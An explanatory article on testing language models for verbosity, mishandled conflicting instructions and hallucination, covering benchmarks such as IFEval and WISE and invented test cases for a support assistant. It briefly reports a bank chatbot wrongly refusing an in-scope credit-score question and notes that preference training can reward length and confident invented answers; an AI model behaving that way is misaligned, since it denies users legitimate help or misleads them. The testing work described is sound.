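# Testing language models for verbosity, mishandled conflicting instructions, and hallucination

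## The three failures and the terms used to test for them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies build these models into support chats, search tools and writing software, and the developers usually write their own tests of the model's behavior before release. Three failures recur across very different products. A response can be verbose, meaning longer than the task or the instructions allow. It can mishandle instructions that contradict each other. It can also contain a hallucination, which is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the supplied source does not support.

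In an invented example of the failures developers look for, a user types "One word only: what is the capital of Australia?" The model replies that the capital is Canberra, adds that the city was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and offers to say more. The facts are correct, but the response fails because the user asked for one word.

Another user pastes in a report and asks for a one-sentence summary, then adds that each of the report's four findings must get its own sentence. No response can do both. The model writes four sentences and never mentions the one-sentence request. A reader who skims the result has no sign that the model dropped an instruction.

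A camera owner asks the manufacturer's chat assistant how to schedule a photograph for sunrise. The camera has no such function, but the model directs the owner to a nonexistent "Sunrise" option in the settings menu, in the same even tone it would use for a real one.

### How a deployed model receives text

The operator is the company or developer that deploys the model in a product, and the user is the person talking to it. The operator supplies mainly the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave ("Answer in English, in at most 60 words"). The model then reads the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, and often tool results, which are text that another program returns when the model calls it, such as a search result or a customer's order record.

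Software sends all this as a list of messages, each labelled with its role. The example request on Liquid AI's *LFM2-1.2B* page, which documents a small model, has just one message, with the role "user" and the content "What is the capital of France?" A template then joins the messages into a single string with markers between them, and a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, the word fragments that the model works on. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software must resend the earlier turns each time.

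The model receives one long sequence in which only the wording and the role markers separate the operator's text from the user's, or from a web page that a search tool fetched. Contradictions arise easily because the operator wrote the system prompt without seeing the user's message. A developer who pastes in only the user's question is testing a different input from the one the product will send.

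A model can give different outputs for the same input. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. With scores *z* and temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the lower-scoring token is drawn about 27% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 and about 16% of the time at 0.6. At 0, the software always takes the higher-scoring token. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

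Default temperatures vary even within one product. Sarvam AI's documentation for *Sarvam-105B* gives a default of 1.0 when reasoning (text the model generates before the visible answer) is on and 0.6 when it is off. Reasoning also counts towards the cap on output length, so a low cap can leave no room for the answer, and a careless test would then grade an empty response. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports scores at temperature 0 for reproducibility, whereas *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) samples three responses per prompt at 0.6 and averages the results. If an operator's product runs at 1.0, a test at 0 is repeatable but misses some of what users will see.

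A provider can also change the model that an operator is using. Sarvam AI recently put new weights (the numbers that training produces) behind its existing model names and told customers they didn't need to change their code. The same requests then went to what was in effect a different model.

### Test cases, graders and pass rates

A constraint is one checkable requirement on a response, such as "at most 60 words". A test case is an input to the model and a rule for deciding whether the response passes. The input means everything described above, including the system prompt and earlier turns. A suite is a set of test cases run together.

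A good test suite also includes control cases, which lack the feature that provokes the failure. The control for the Canberra question might ask for a paragraph on how Australia chose its capital. A model that answers this in one word has overcorrected. Controls also help developers detect a lack of basic ability. If a model cannot write a one-sentence summary even when that is the only instruction, developers can learn little about how it handles contradiction from its failure on the contradictory request.

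The grader decides whether a response passes or fails. It may be a code check (a program that applies a fixed rule), a model judge (a language model asked to grade another model's response), or a person. A code check works well for word limits. It is harder to write a rule that detects whether a reply openly admits that two instructions clash, so that usually needs a model judge or a person.

The pass rate is the share of graded responses that pass, but graders sometimes fail to return a verdict. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* excludes any response for which the model judge's output was unreadable on all three attempts. Such responses count in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the pass rate is too high if most of them are odd or broken.

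### Public benchmarks and private suites

A public benchmark is a published suite of tests that anyone can run on any model to compare it with others. One example is the research institute Ai2's IFBench, which is based on the kinds of conditions users attach to a request, such as how many sentences a summary should have, how informal a rewrite should sound, or which words to use or leave out (Ai2, 2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, added IFBench to its overall index in 2025, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists IFBench among additional evaluations outside the index.

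A benchmark is useful when it distinguishes between models, so a case that every model passes adds nothing. For an operator deciding whether to ship a product, that same case may be worth keeping in a private suite for years, because a failure on it would have serious consequences. An average also hides which kinds of failure occurred, which is what an operator most wants to know. A pass rate of 95% may be fine if the other 5% of replies are a few words too long, but unacceptable if they contain invented refund terms. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which tracks published scores on a benchmark described below, advises readers to use the scores to shortlist models and then check a model's fit for their own workload.

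Some organisations use both in-house tests and public benchmarks. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), for example, describes a model built to cover one company's mix of requests, and reports its results on in-house tests of instruction following and on public benchmarks.

Another kind of public comparison, the site Arena, has no pass rule. Visitors vote between responses without knowing which model wrote them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 cautions in its weekly digest of the rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

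The same distinction matters in training, where developers use these preferences to shape the model. Raters see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a second model to predict the raters' picks, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with that predictor. If raters lean towards longer answers because they look thorough, the model is rewarded for length whether or not the question called for it. Confidence can be rewarded in a similar way, because a rater who does not know the answer cannot mark down a wrong date but can easily see which response hesitates. The strength of these effects depends on the raters, their guidelines and whatever else the developer trains for, but they push the model towards verbosity and hallucination.

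### IFEval and checking by program

In 2023, researchers mostly relied on people or another model to judge whether a model had followed instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) objected that human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that evaluation by a model is limited by the judge model's ability. Some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", are also too vague for anyone to say exactly when a text obeys them. Their benchmark, IFEval, therefore uses only instructions that a simple program can verify.

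"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" defines 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum or maximum number of words, a keyword that must appear a set number of times, output in JSON (a structured data format), and a ban on commas. To build the final set of 541 prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and then to vary the phrasing, and finally checked and edited the prompts by hand.

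Inspect Evals' *IFEval* page, part of a collection of ready-made tests hosted by the UK government, shows how the scoring works on one of them. The prompt asks for a summary of more than 300 words of a Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Three small programs run on the response, and each returns true or false. The scorer can then count by prompt, where a single false fails the whole response, or by constraint, where each verdict counts separately. (It can also count strictly or loosely, the loose version forgiving such things as an opening "Sure, here it is".)

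A model's score can change a good deal depending on whether it is counted by prompt or by constraint. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a fine-tuned version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed 380 of the 541 prompts (70.24%) and met 647 of the 834 constraints inside them (77.58%). The 161 failed prompts contained 187 broken constraints, so at least 135 of those responses broke exactly one. The count by prompt is more useful to an operator whose software rejects any malformed reply, while the count by constraint is more useful to a developer trying to find out which instruction causes trouble.

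IFEval is now largely solved. In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues ran it on GPT-4 and a small Google model. GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 76.89% of prompts, and the Google model did so in 43.07%. The highest score that LLM Reference traces to a model card (the developer's own page documenting a model) is 96.66, which Liquid AI reported for LFM3-1.7B in November 2026. The same month, Sarvam AI reported 96.5 for new weights under an existing model name. Its earlier card for that name lists 84.8, so the new weights may behave considerably differently, though the two runs may also have used different settings.

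Sarvam's 96.5 is the safer figure to compare with GPT-4's, since both are strict scores for whole prompts. For an earlier model, Liquid AI reported an average of the strict and loose scores by prompt and by constraint. The same averaging would have raised GPT-4's 2023 result from 76.89 to 81.28 for the same responses.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that one common set-up runs the program's checks on the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so a forbidden comma in text the user never sees can fail a response. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) strips out the reasoning before grading, which is the sensible choice for a product that shows users only the final answer.

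High scores also partly reflect familiarity with the constraints being tested. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench from 58 new constraints and found that most models had overfitted to the old ones. In Alibaba Cloud's release table for its Qwen3.5 models, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 90.9 on IFEval and 58.0 on IFBench.

### Why one suite covers all three failures

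Of the three failures, IFEval can detect only excess length. Zhou and colleagues filtered out prompts with conflicting instructions, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so the benchmark doesn't show what a model does when it cannot comply. Its programs also don't check whether answers are true. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and the word counter would accept any name. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, partly addresses this by giving zero to any response that is incoherent or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets, but a fluent false answer would still pass.

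Even if an operator adds a separate test for each missing failure, working on them one at a time is difficult because the easiest fix for one often causes another. A developer can reduce verbosity by telling the model to be brief, but this can favor an invented answer such as "Yes, under Settings" over a longer admission that the camera's manual describes no sunrise option. Disclosure, where the response tells the reader that the instructions conflict, also takes words and cannot fit within a one-word limit. Hallucination has an even simpler fix in abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. A model that always abstains never invents a feature, but it is useless to the camera's owner.

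Model developers face a similar trade-off on a larger scale. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes balancing safety, which requires refusing some requests, with helpfulness, which requires complying, as a key technical challenge. An operator might cut the word limit in the system prompt from 100 to 60, rerun the length cases and see the pass rate rise. The operator would also need to run the conflict and hallucination cases on the new prompt to find out whether the model shortened its answers by leaving out warnings.

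## Writing test cases from a product's requirements

Before an operator can rerun its tests on a new prompt, it must write down what the product should do and turn that into cases. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish advice on this, though according to OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), no definitive process has emerged yet. The steps they recommend are mostly the same. The operator states the required behaviour and reduces it to something a reviewer can observe. It then collects failures, sorts them into types and writes cases for each type, including controls. It also sets some cases aside and doesn't look at them while working on the prompt.

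### The support assistant

A hypothetical company sells invoicing software and runs a support assistant on its website. For each question, a search tool fetches the relevant help pages and adds them to the model's input. The system prompt sets three rules: answer in at most 60 words unless the user asks for detail, never use a table, and make only claims that the help pages support.

The company's suite, also invented, has 120 cases, 40 each for verbosity, mishandled conflicts between instructions, and hallucination. Ten in each group are controls, and the other 90 cases are meant to provoke a failure.

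### Repairing a vague rule

Suppose the company's first system prompt said only "Be brief." A user asks how to switch from monthly to annual billing, and the assistant replies in 85 words, with three steps and a warning that the company does not refund the current month. One reviewer passes the reply because everything in it is useful. Another fails it because the steps alone would have been enough. Both verdicts are consistent with the rule, so rereading it won't settle the disagreement. This case fails the standard in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that two experts in the subject should independently reach the same verdict.

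To fix the rule, the company has to ask why it wanted short replies. Its chat window shows about 60 words without scrolling, so it sets the limit at 60. It also decides that even a short reply must include the refund warning. The test case now requires at most 60 words and a mention of the refund, and both reviewers fail the 85-word reply. To show that the case can be passed, the company writes a reference answer that meets both conditions: "Go to Settings, open Billing and choose Annual. The new plan starts today, and we don't refund the rest of the current month."

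The reviewers may then disagree about the exception, such as whether "Can you walk me through it?" is a request for detail. The company decides that it is, but that a complicated question alone is not. This decision belongs in the system prompt as well as in the reviewers' notes, since a model shouldn't fail for breaking a rule it wasn't given. Anthropic describes that mistake in a public coding benchmark, where one task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader checked one particular place.

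Practitioners often need several rounds to narrow a broad quality. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 14 described doing this. One narrowed "useful" to saving money or improving quality, which a company can measure. Another narrowed "appropriate" to an appropriate tone and persona for the context, but two reviewers could still disagree about the tone.

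A product's requirements don't necessarily all belong in the system prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and compared how well models met each one when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. In 41.1% of the unstated cases, the models still met the requirement at least 98% of the time. But when the model changed, performance on unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% as performance on stated ones. Adding more requirements to the prompt also lowered performance, by as much as 19%.

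Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones need fewer rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes cutting over 80% of the system prompt for its coding assistant, Claude Code, with no measurable loss on coding tests. Anthropic's staff had found single requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The new prompt replaces fixed limits on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

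The 60-word limit has to stay in the support assistant's prompt because it comes from the size of a chat window, which the model has no information about. An instruction to be polite could probably be removed, but the test for politeness should remain because the next model may behave differently.

### Collecting and sorting failures

Anthropic recommends starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, taken from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks developers already do by hand. A company that has not launched its product yet can read the output of an early version, and OpenAI suggests reviewing 50 to 100 examples.

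Complaints are a biased sample of failures. Customers notice when a reply is too long, but someone who receives an invented refund term may believe it and not complain. A thumbs-down also doesn't reveal what went wrong, as a practitioner in legal research told van der Maden and colleagues, so some teams add a menu of likely reasons. OpenAI uses models to search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, and found that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for model behaviour. This helps reviewers decide what to read first. The support company would also have to check a random sample of conversations with satisfied users against its help pages to find false answers that users believed.

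OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) describes how to categorize the errors found in testing. A reviewer reads about 50 failing conversations and gives each error a plain label, without using preset categories. In OpenAI's example of a letting agency's assistant, the labels include "bot suggested a tour time that wasn't available" and "the link to the floorplan was broken". The reviewer then groups the labels, here into scheduling errors and formatting errors, and counts each group to decide where to focus.

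For the invented support assistant, labels such as "repeats the question" and "offers more help at the end" would both fall under verbosity, but they need separate cases because a change to the prompt might fix one and not the other. Cases shouldn't be chosen by frequency alone. OpenAI advises adding cases that are rare but have serious consequences, and a wrong statement about deleting a customer's financial records would qualify even if the assistant had never made one.

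A single failure can yield a rule and several test cases. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) gives the example of a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions. A user asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses because it treats this as a question about employment. The developer marks the refusal as wrong and records the reason, which is that credit scores are within scope whatever else the user mentions. A model then writes three similar questions, perhaps with housing in place of jobs. If the chatbot refuses those as well, the developer adds the rule to the prompt and all the questions to the test suite. If it refuses only some, the stated reason was too broad. Lee and Kahng built software for this because the five practitioners they interviewed mostly kept their test cases as informal lists in shared documents.

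### CheckList and its three types of test

Writing tests from a list of required behaviours comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the practice to language software with a method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid with abilities as rows, such as handling negation or people's names, and three types of test as columns. The tester then tries to think of a test for each cell, without needing to know how the model works inside.

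Many of their examples concern sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. For example, "I didn't love the food" should be labeled negative, and a template that swaps in other negations, verbs and nouns produces many more such sentences. Google's commercial model failed 76.4% of these tests.

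An invariance test changes part of the input that should not affect the output. For example, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment, but changing locations altered the Google model's prediction 20.8% of the time. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the sentiment score more positive, but similar additions raised the score noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

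All three types suit the support assistant, but an invariance test has to compare verdicts and ignore wording, because a language model may word its reply differently each time. A plain question about resetting a password, with a 60-word limit, is a minimum functionality test. Misspelling "password" gives an invariance test, since the reply should still pass. For a directional test, the company can delete the relevant passage from the help page, and the assistant should then abstain.

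Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people find bugs. The Microsoft team behind a heavily used sentiment product spent about five hours with it and found many bugs that the team's existing tests had missed. In another study, 18 people each tested a model for two hours. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198 but added less than one bug per person. Each group had only six people, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the list of what to test matters much more than the number of cases.

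### One full case for each failure

All three invented cases use the support assistant's system prompt, and each has a control. In the verbosity case, the user asks how to change the email address on an account. The help page has about 200 words, most of them background. A reply passes if it has at most 60 words and includes both necessary steps. The reference answer has 17 words: "Open Settings, choose Account and enter the new address. Then click the link in the confirmation email." In the control, the user also asks for a detailed explanation, including what happens to invoices already sent. The 60-word limit no longer applies, and a reply that leaves out the invoices fails.

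In the conflict case, the user asks for a table of the three plans and their prices, which the help page gives as $9, $19 and $39 a month. The operator's ban on tables overrides this request. A reply passes if it gives each plan's correct price without a table, as in "I can't show a table here. Solo costs $9 a month, Team $19 and Business $39." The company records separately whether the reply mentions the restriction, because none of its three rules requires it. The control is the question "What do the three plans cost?" A reply to it passes if it gives the prices and doesn't mention tables.

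In the hallucination case, a user asks where to turn on automatic late fees. The help page describes automatic payment reminders, under Settings and then Reminders, but doesn't mention late fees. A reply fails if it says where to turn on late fees or states that the software has them. It passes if it says that the help pages don't cover late fees, and it may also point to the reminders. In the control case, the user asks where to turn on the reminders, and a reply fails if it declines to answer.

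Code can check the word limit and the ban on tables. The control cases follow a lesson from Anthropic's tests of web search in its Claude assistant. A model that searched for everything would have scored well on a suite containing only questions that need a search, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic also warns that if a strong model never passes a case in many attempts, the case is probably broken.

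### Where the inputs come from

The user's message in a test case can come from a real conversation, a staff member, a template or another model. Most test suites need a mixture of these.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | High for current users | Follows actual use, so rare problems need a lot of traffic | Cheap to collect, slow to read and label | Personal details must come out first |
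| Hand-written prompts | Often too tidy | Good for known rules, poor for surprises | High per case | No user data |
| Templates | Low, as cases resemble each other | Many variants of one pattern | Low once the template exists | No user data |
| Model-written prompts that people review | Depends on the instructions | Broad if the developer specifies what to vary | Cheap to write, moderate to review | No user data, unless the model received real examples |

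The strongest case for testing with real conversations comes from a method OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the developer takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off at a certain point and has the new model write the next reply. The developer can then increase coverage by using more computing power, without staff having to invent more prompts. The method requires heavy traffic, which a small software company may not have. It also tests one reply at a time, in conversations that an earlier model helped to shape, so it cannot show how users would have responded to the new model.

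Prompts that people invent for tests tend to look like exam questions. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) criticises well-known benchmarks for formal wording that resembles standardised tests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that a model may recognise hand-written or synthetic prompts as tests, and they examine whether outsiders without access to private logs can use public chat records instead. A company can make its own prompts less polished by adding the awkward inputs listed in OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, such as typos, several questions in one message and a customer message that says only "returns".

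How often model-written test prompts expose failures depends heavily on how the prompts are requested. Lee and Kahng tried three kinds of request on a content-moderation task, with fixed rules deciding what counted as a failure. Only 3.1% of prompts exposed a failure when they asked for typical user inputs, compared with 49.7% when they asked for inputs that would make the model fail and 63.5% when they asked for cases near the unclear edges of the policy. A suite of such edge cases finds faults efficiently, but its pass rate will be far lower than the share of real users who get a good answer. To avoid near-identical prompts, OpenAI recommends choosing a few dimensions, such as the type of customer and the purpose of the message, and asking for cases that match each combination.

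Synthetic cases are not necessarily easier or harder than real ones. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compared 27 real contradictions in company material with 282 synthetic ones. Five models recognised the two kinds about equally well, with a difference of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. With so few real examples, the researchers could only rule out a gap larger than 0.2, and a smaller gap could still matter to an operator. The models did, however, score 0.143 lower for faithfulness on the synthetic cases.

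### Keeping some cases unseen

A developer who can see a failing test case will edit the prompt until it passes, but the edit may fix only that case. If several replies end with "Let me know if you need anything else", the developer might ban that sentence, and the model might write "Happy to help further" instead. The results on the visible cases would improve, but customers would still get an unnecessary closing line.

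The support company therefore holds out 24 of its 120 cases, eight for each failure, two of which are controls. Its developers edit the prompt using the other 96 and run the full suite only when they think a version is ready. Cases from the same template or complaint stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the held-out cases would be near-copies of ones the developers have studied. If someone changes the prompt because of a failure on a held-out case, that case joins the working set and the company writes a replacement. Anthropic used a held-out set this way to compare tools written by its staff with versions that Claude had improved.

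### Twenty prompts on 256 models

A very small suite can also be run on many models. In October 2025, Young, Gillins and Matthews ran 20 prompts on 256 models for *When Models Can't Follow*. They wanted prompts that covered a range of instructions, from reversing letters to producing valid JSON, and had unambiguous answers that a program could verify efficiently. To exclude broken connections, they first asked all 331 models on the OpenRouter service for the capital of France and kept those whose reply included "Paris".

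Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 0 and with a ten-second limit. A program compared the reply with the expected output, first strictly and then allowing for harmless differences such as extra spaces in JSON. The pass rate across 5,120 attempts was 43.7%, with one model passing every prompt and ten passing none. Pass rates for individual prompts ranged from 2.7% on one that asked for five successive changes to a string of letters and digits to 80.1% on one that asked models to ignore words in curly brackets.

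Young and colleagues were surprised that models did worse at simple letter-shuffling than at mathematics, but the wording of the prompts explains much of the difference. A test named for finding the first prime above 10,000 had a pass rate of 66.4%, compared with 7.8% for one that involved reversing five letters. However, the prime-number prompt, as printed in the appendix, contains the instruction to output exactly "10007", so the model only has to copy. Twelve of the 20 prompts contain their own answer in this way, and their pass rates average 60.8%, compared with 18.0% for the eight that require the model to work something out. The paper also reports inconsistent pass rates for two of its tests, giving 96.1% and 14.8% in the discussion but 70.7% and 5.5% in the chart.

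A suite of this size is small enough to run on every new model, and a developer can read every reply. Reading them matters for the ten models that passed nothing. All ten had named Paris, and most prompts required only copying, so the time limit or extra text around the answers may be to blame. The suite can separate a model that passes 19 prompts from one that passes four, but it cannot reliably rank models at 75% and 80%, because that gap is a single prompt answered once. Most skills have only one prompt, so a developer also cannot tell whether a model that fails to reverse "Richa" would fail on other words. None of the 20 prompts sets a length limit, contains conflicting instructions or asks about something the model might not know, so an operator would need other cases to test for verbosity, mishandled conflicts and hallucination.

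## Testing whether a model gives short answers when told to

Testers check for short answers in three situations. Some prompts set an explicit limit, such as "exactly five words" or the support assistant's 60-word limit, which a program can grade by counting. Others make a general request, such as "be brief". This doesn't give a number to check against, so the tester has to compare the reply with what the model writes when nobody asks for brevity. Many prompts don't mention length, but a short answer is plainly enough, as with "What is the capital of Australia?" For these, someone must decide in advance what a sufficient answer looks like. A model can do well in one situation and badly in another, so an operator should report the results for each separately.

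### What counts as a word

Suppose a user asks a model what H2O is commonly called and tells it to answer in exactly five words. The model replies "\*\*Answer:\*\* H2O is commonly called water." (The asterisks are Markdown, which many chat windows display as bold type.) A program that splits the text at spaces counts six words, or five without the label. Whether the reply passes depends on whether the label counts, and the tester may never have written a rule for that.

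Published rules for counting words differ. For the WISE benchmark, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the whole visible output at spaces and line breaks. This counts labels, headings and any hyphen standing alone at the start of a list item, so a list of five steps marked with hyphens gains five "words". A hyphenated compound such as "multiply-by-seven" counts as one word, while the example counter in GNU's *What Constitutes a Word or Symbol?*, part of a programming manual, counts it as three because it treats a hyphen like a space.

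Some limits are set in characters, sentences or tokens instead of words. Characters are easy to count, but counting sentences requires a rule for abbreviations and list items. Providers usually charge by the token, so token limits are useful for controlling cost, but each model's tokeniser splits text differently, so 100 tokens is not the same amount of text for every model. Testers also differ in how they treat near misses. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) allows a margin of 10 words or 10 tokens around the target but none for sentences. A fixed 10-word margin is proportionally stricter for longer targets, since it is 10% of a 100-word target but 2.5% of a 400-word one.

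The support company's limit comes from the size of its chat window, so the company counts the text as the window displays it. Labels count because they take up space. List markers don't count as words, and a hyphenated compound counts as one word. These choices won't change the result for a typical 40-word reply, but they can for a 61-word reply.

### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval's strict score checks a response exactly as the model wrote it. Its loose score also checks versions in which a program has removed the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This keeps an opening line such as "Sure, here it is" from failing a response that otherwise follows the instruction.

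The reply about H2O fails the loose check because removing the asterisks leaves the word "Answer:" in place, and deleting the only line deletes the answer too. The reply would have passed if the model had put the label on a line of its own.

Loose scoring can pass replies that exceed a maximum length. If the support assistant writes a 50-word paragraph followed by a 40-word one, the customer sees 90 words, but the reply passes because deleting either paragraph brings the count below 60. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can accept a wrong word count, and they use it only to complement the strict score. The support company should judge replies by the strict score and use the loose score for diagnosis. A reply that passes only under loose scoring may have an opening or closing line that a change to the prompt could remove.

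### The same limit in different words

Even with a fixed counting rule, the pass rate depends on how the tester words the limit. WISE has 100 short tasks, such as naming the largest planet, each with a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Zhan and colleagues ran each task three times per wording on thirteen models from seven providers, changing only the sentence that sets the limit. They left two Gemini models out of the main comparisons because those models' saved replies averaged only about three words, and they couldn't rule out a fault in how their software had extracted the replies.

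For nine of the remaining models, they compared four wordings:

| Wording of the limit | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

Negative wording is only part of the explanation. The sentence that puts the number at the end has no negative wording, yet models did almost as badly with it as with "Avoid". In a separate comparison of eleven models, the models did as well with "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" as with the plain instruction.

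Zhan and colleagues summarise such results with a mean, a worst-form score and a gap. Each wording has a pass rate, pooled over models, tasks and repeats. The mean is the average of these rates, the worst-form score is the lowest, and the gap is the highest minus the lowest. For the four wordings in the table, the mean is 43.4%, the worst-form score is 33.8% and the gap is 21.1 percentage points. These figures depend on which wordings the tester includes, and adding another can lower the worst-form score but never raise it.

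The instruction's wording also affected how the models ranked. The researchers compared the order of all 55 pairs of the eleven models under the plain instruction and under "Use no word count except N". One pair tied, and 13 of the other 54 (24.1%) reversed order. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the plain instruction, with 80.7%. Under the other wording it fell to fifth, with 24.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, with 41.7%.

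Few operators would write "Use no word count except N", and it is slightly unclear even to people. Five readers took it to require exactly N words in 90% of their judgments. "Your answer should have no length other than N words" is a fairer comparison, because all five always took it to require exactly N words, as they did the plain instruction. The models' pass rate was still 12.2 points lower with this wording than with the plain instruction.

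Wording affects pass rates less when the limit is looser. When the target was a range of 8 to 12 words, the pass rate across six models was 89.4% with the best wording and 80.6% with the worst. The support assistant's limit of "at most 60 words" is looser still, so the effect will probably be smaller. The company should still test the limit in the exact words of its system prompt, and add some cases where users set limits in their own words.

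### Limits from 16 to 8,192 words

WISE covers only very short targets. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests a much wider range. It combines 360 tasks, including summaries and stories, with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 cases. It counts characters instead of words for tasks in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

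They first calculate the length deviation:

LD = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

A 66-word reply to a request for 60 words has a length deviation (LD) of 0.1. Averaging deviations can mislead, because a reply that is 10% too long cancels one that is 10% too short, so the researchers convert each deviation to a score between 0 and 100. When the prompt asks for an exact length, the score is 100 × exp(5 × LD) if the reply is too short and 100 × exp(−2 × LD) if it is too long. The 66-word reply scores 82, and a 54-word reply scores 61.

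Zhang and colleagues penalise short replies more heavily than long ones because a reader can delete extra text. The support company has the opposite priority because its customers have to scroll through any text that overflows the window. It would need different constants to use this formula.

Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 on exact lengths. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 75.4. Upper limits were much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90. GPT-4o scored 49.1 on exact lengths and 97.0 on upper limits. No model consistently scored above 40 on exact targets of 4,096 words or more.

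A model can meet a generous word limit without being brief. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), average response lengths were close to the limit when it was between 50 and 200 words. When the limit was 1,000 words, they ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models in LIFEBench are now old, but newer ones still differ widely in how well they keep to word limits on long documents. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) told twenty models to write military planning briefs of at most 3,000 words. Seven models never exceeded the limit, including GPT-6 Astra, which wrote 50 briefs. Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30 briefs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it in all 30, averaging 5,239 words. GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words when the prompt set no limit and 2,333 when it did, so it wasn't simply terse by habit.

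### Asking for brevity without a strict limit

A request to "be brief" doesn't set a correct length, so the tester runs each question with and without the request and calculates the reduction. This is 1 minus the ratio of the total length with the request to the total length without it. A single reply may be long by chance, so the totals should cover several runs.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to answer briefly cut the median reply of large models from 197 tokens to 78, a reduction of 60%. The same instructions shortened small models' replies by only 15%. A small reduction doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored the request, because its replies may already have been short. Testers should therefore report the lengths as well as the reduction.

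Asking for an approximate length is a common compromise between "be brief" and a strict limit. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models for complete answers of about 200 words. This shortened the answers by 45.3% overall, but the reduction ranged from 17.5% for one model to 68.4% for another. The researchers then combined the instruction with a mechanism that encourages the model to stop after a certain length. One model's answers to mathematics questions grew from 183 tokens to 260, because they had already been shorter than the target.

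The support company could pair its question about changing an email address with a version that begins "Briefly". The 60-word limit applies to both versions, so the code that checks the limit can't show whether the added word had any effect. The company could run each version five times and require the replies to the second to have a shorter median length and still include both necessary steps.

### Length that nobody asked for

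Users often ask questions without thinking about length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a short answer, to measure how much models write in such cases. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty messages such as "help" or "42", for which the model should usually ask what the user wants. Another 126 are factual questions with one short answer, and 118 are requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear.

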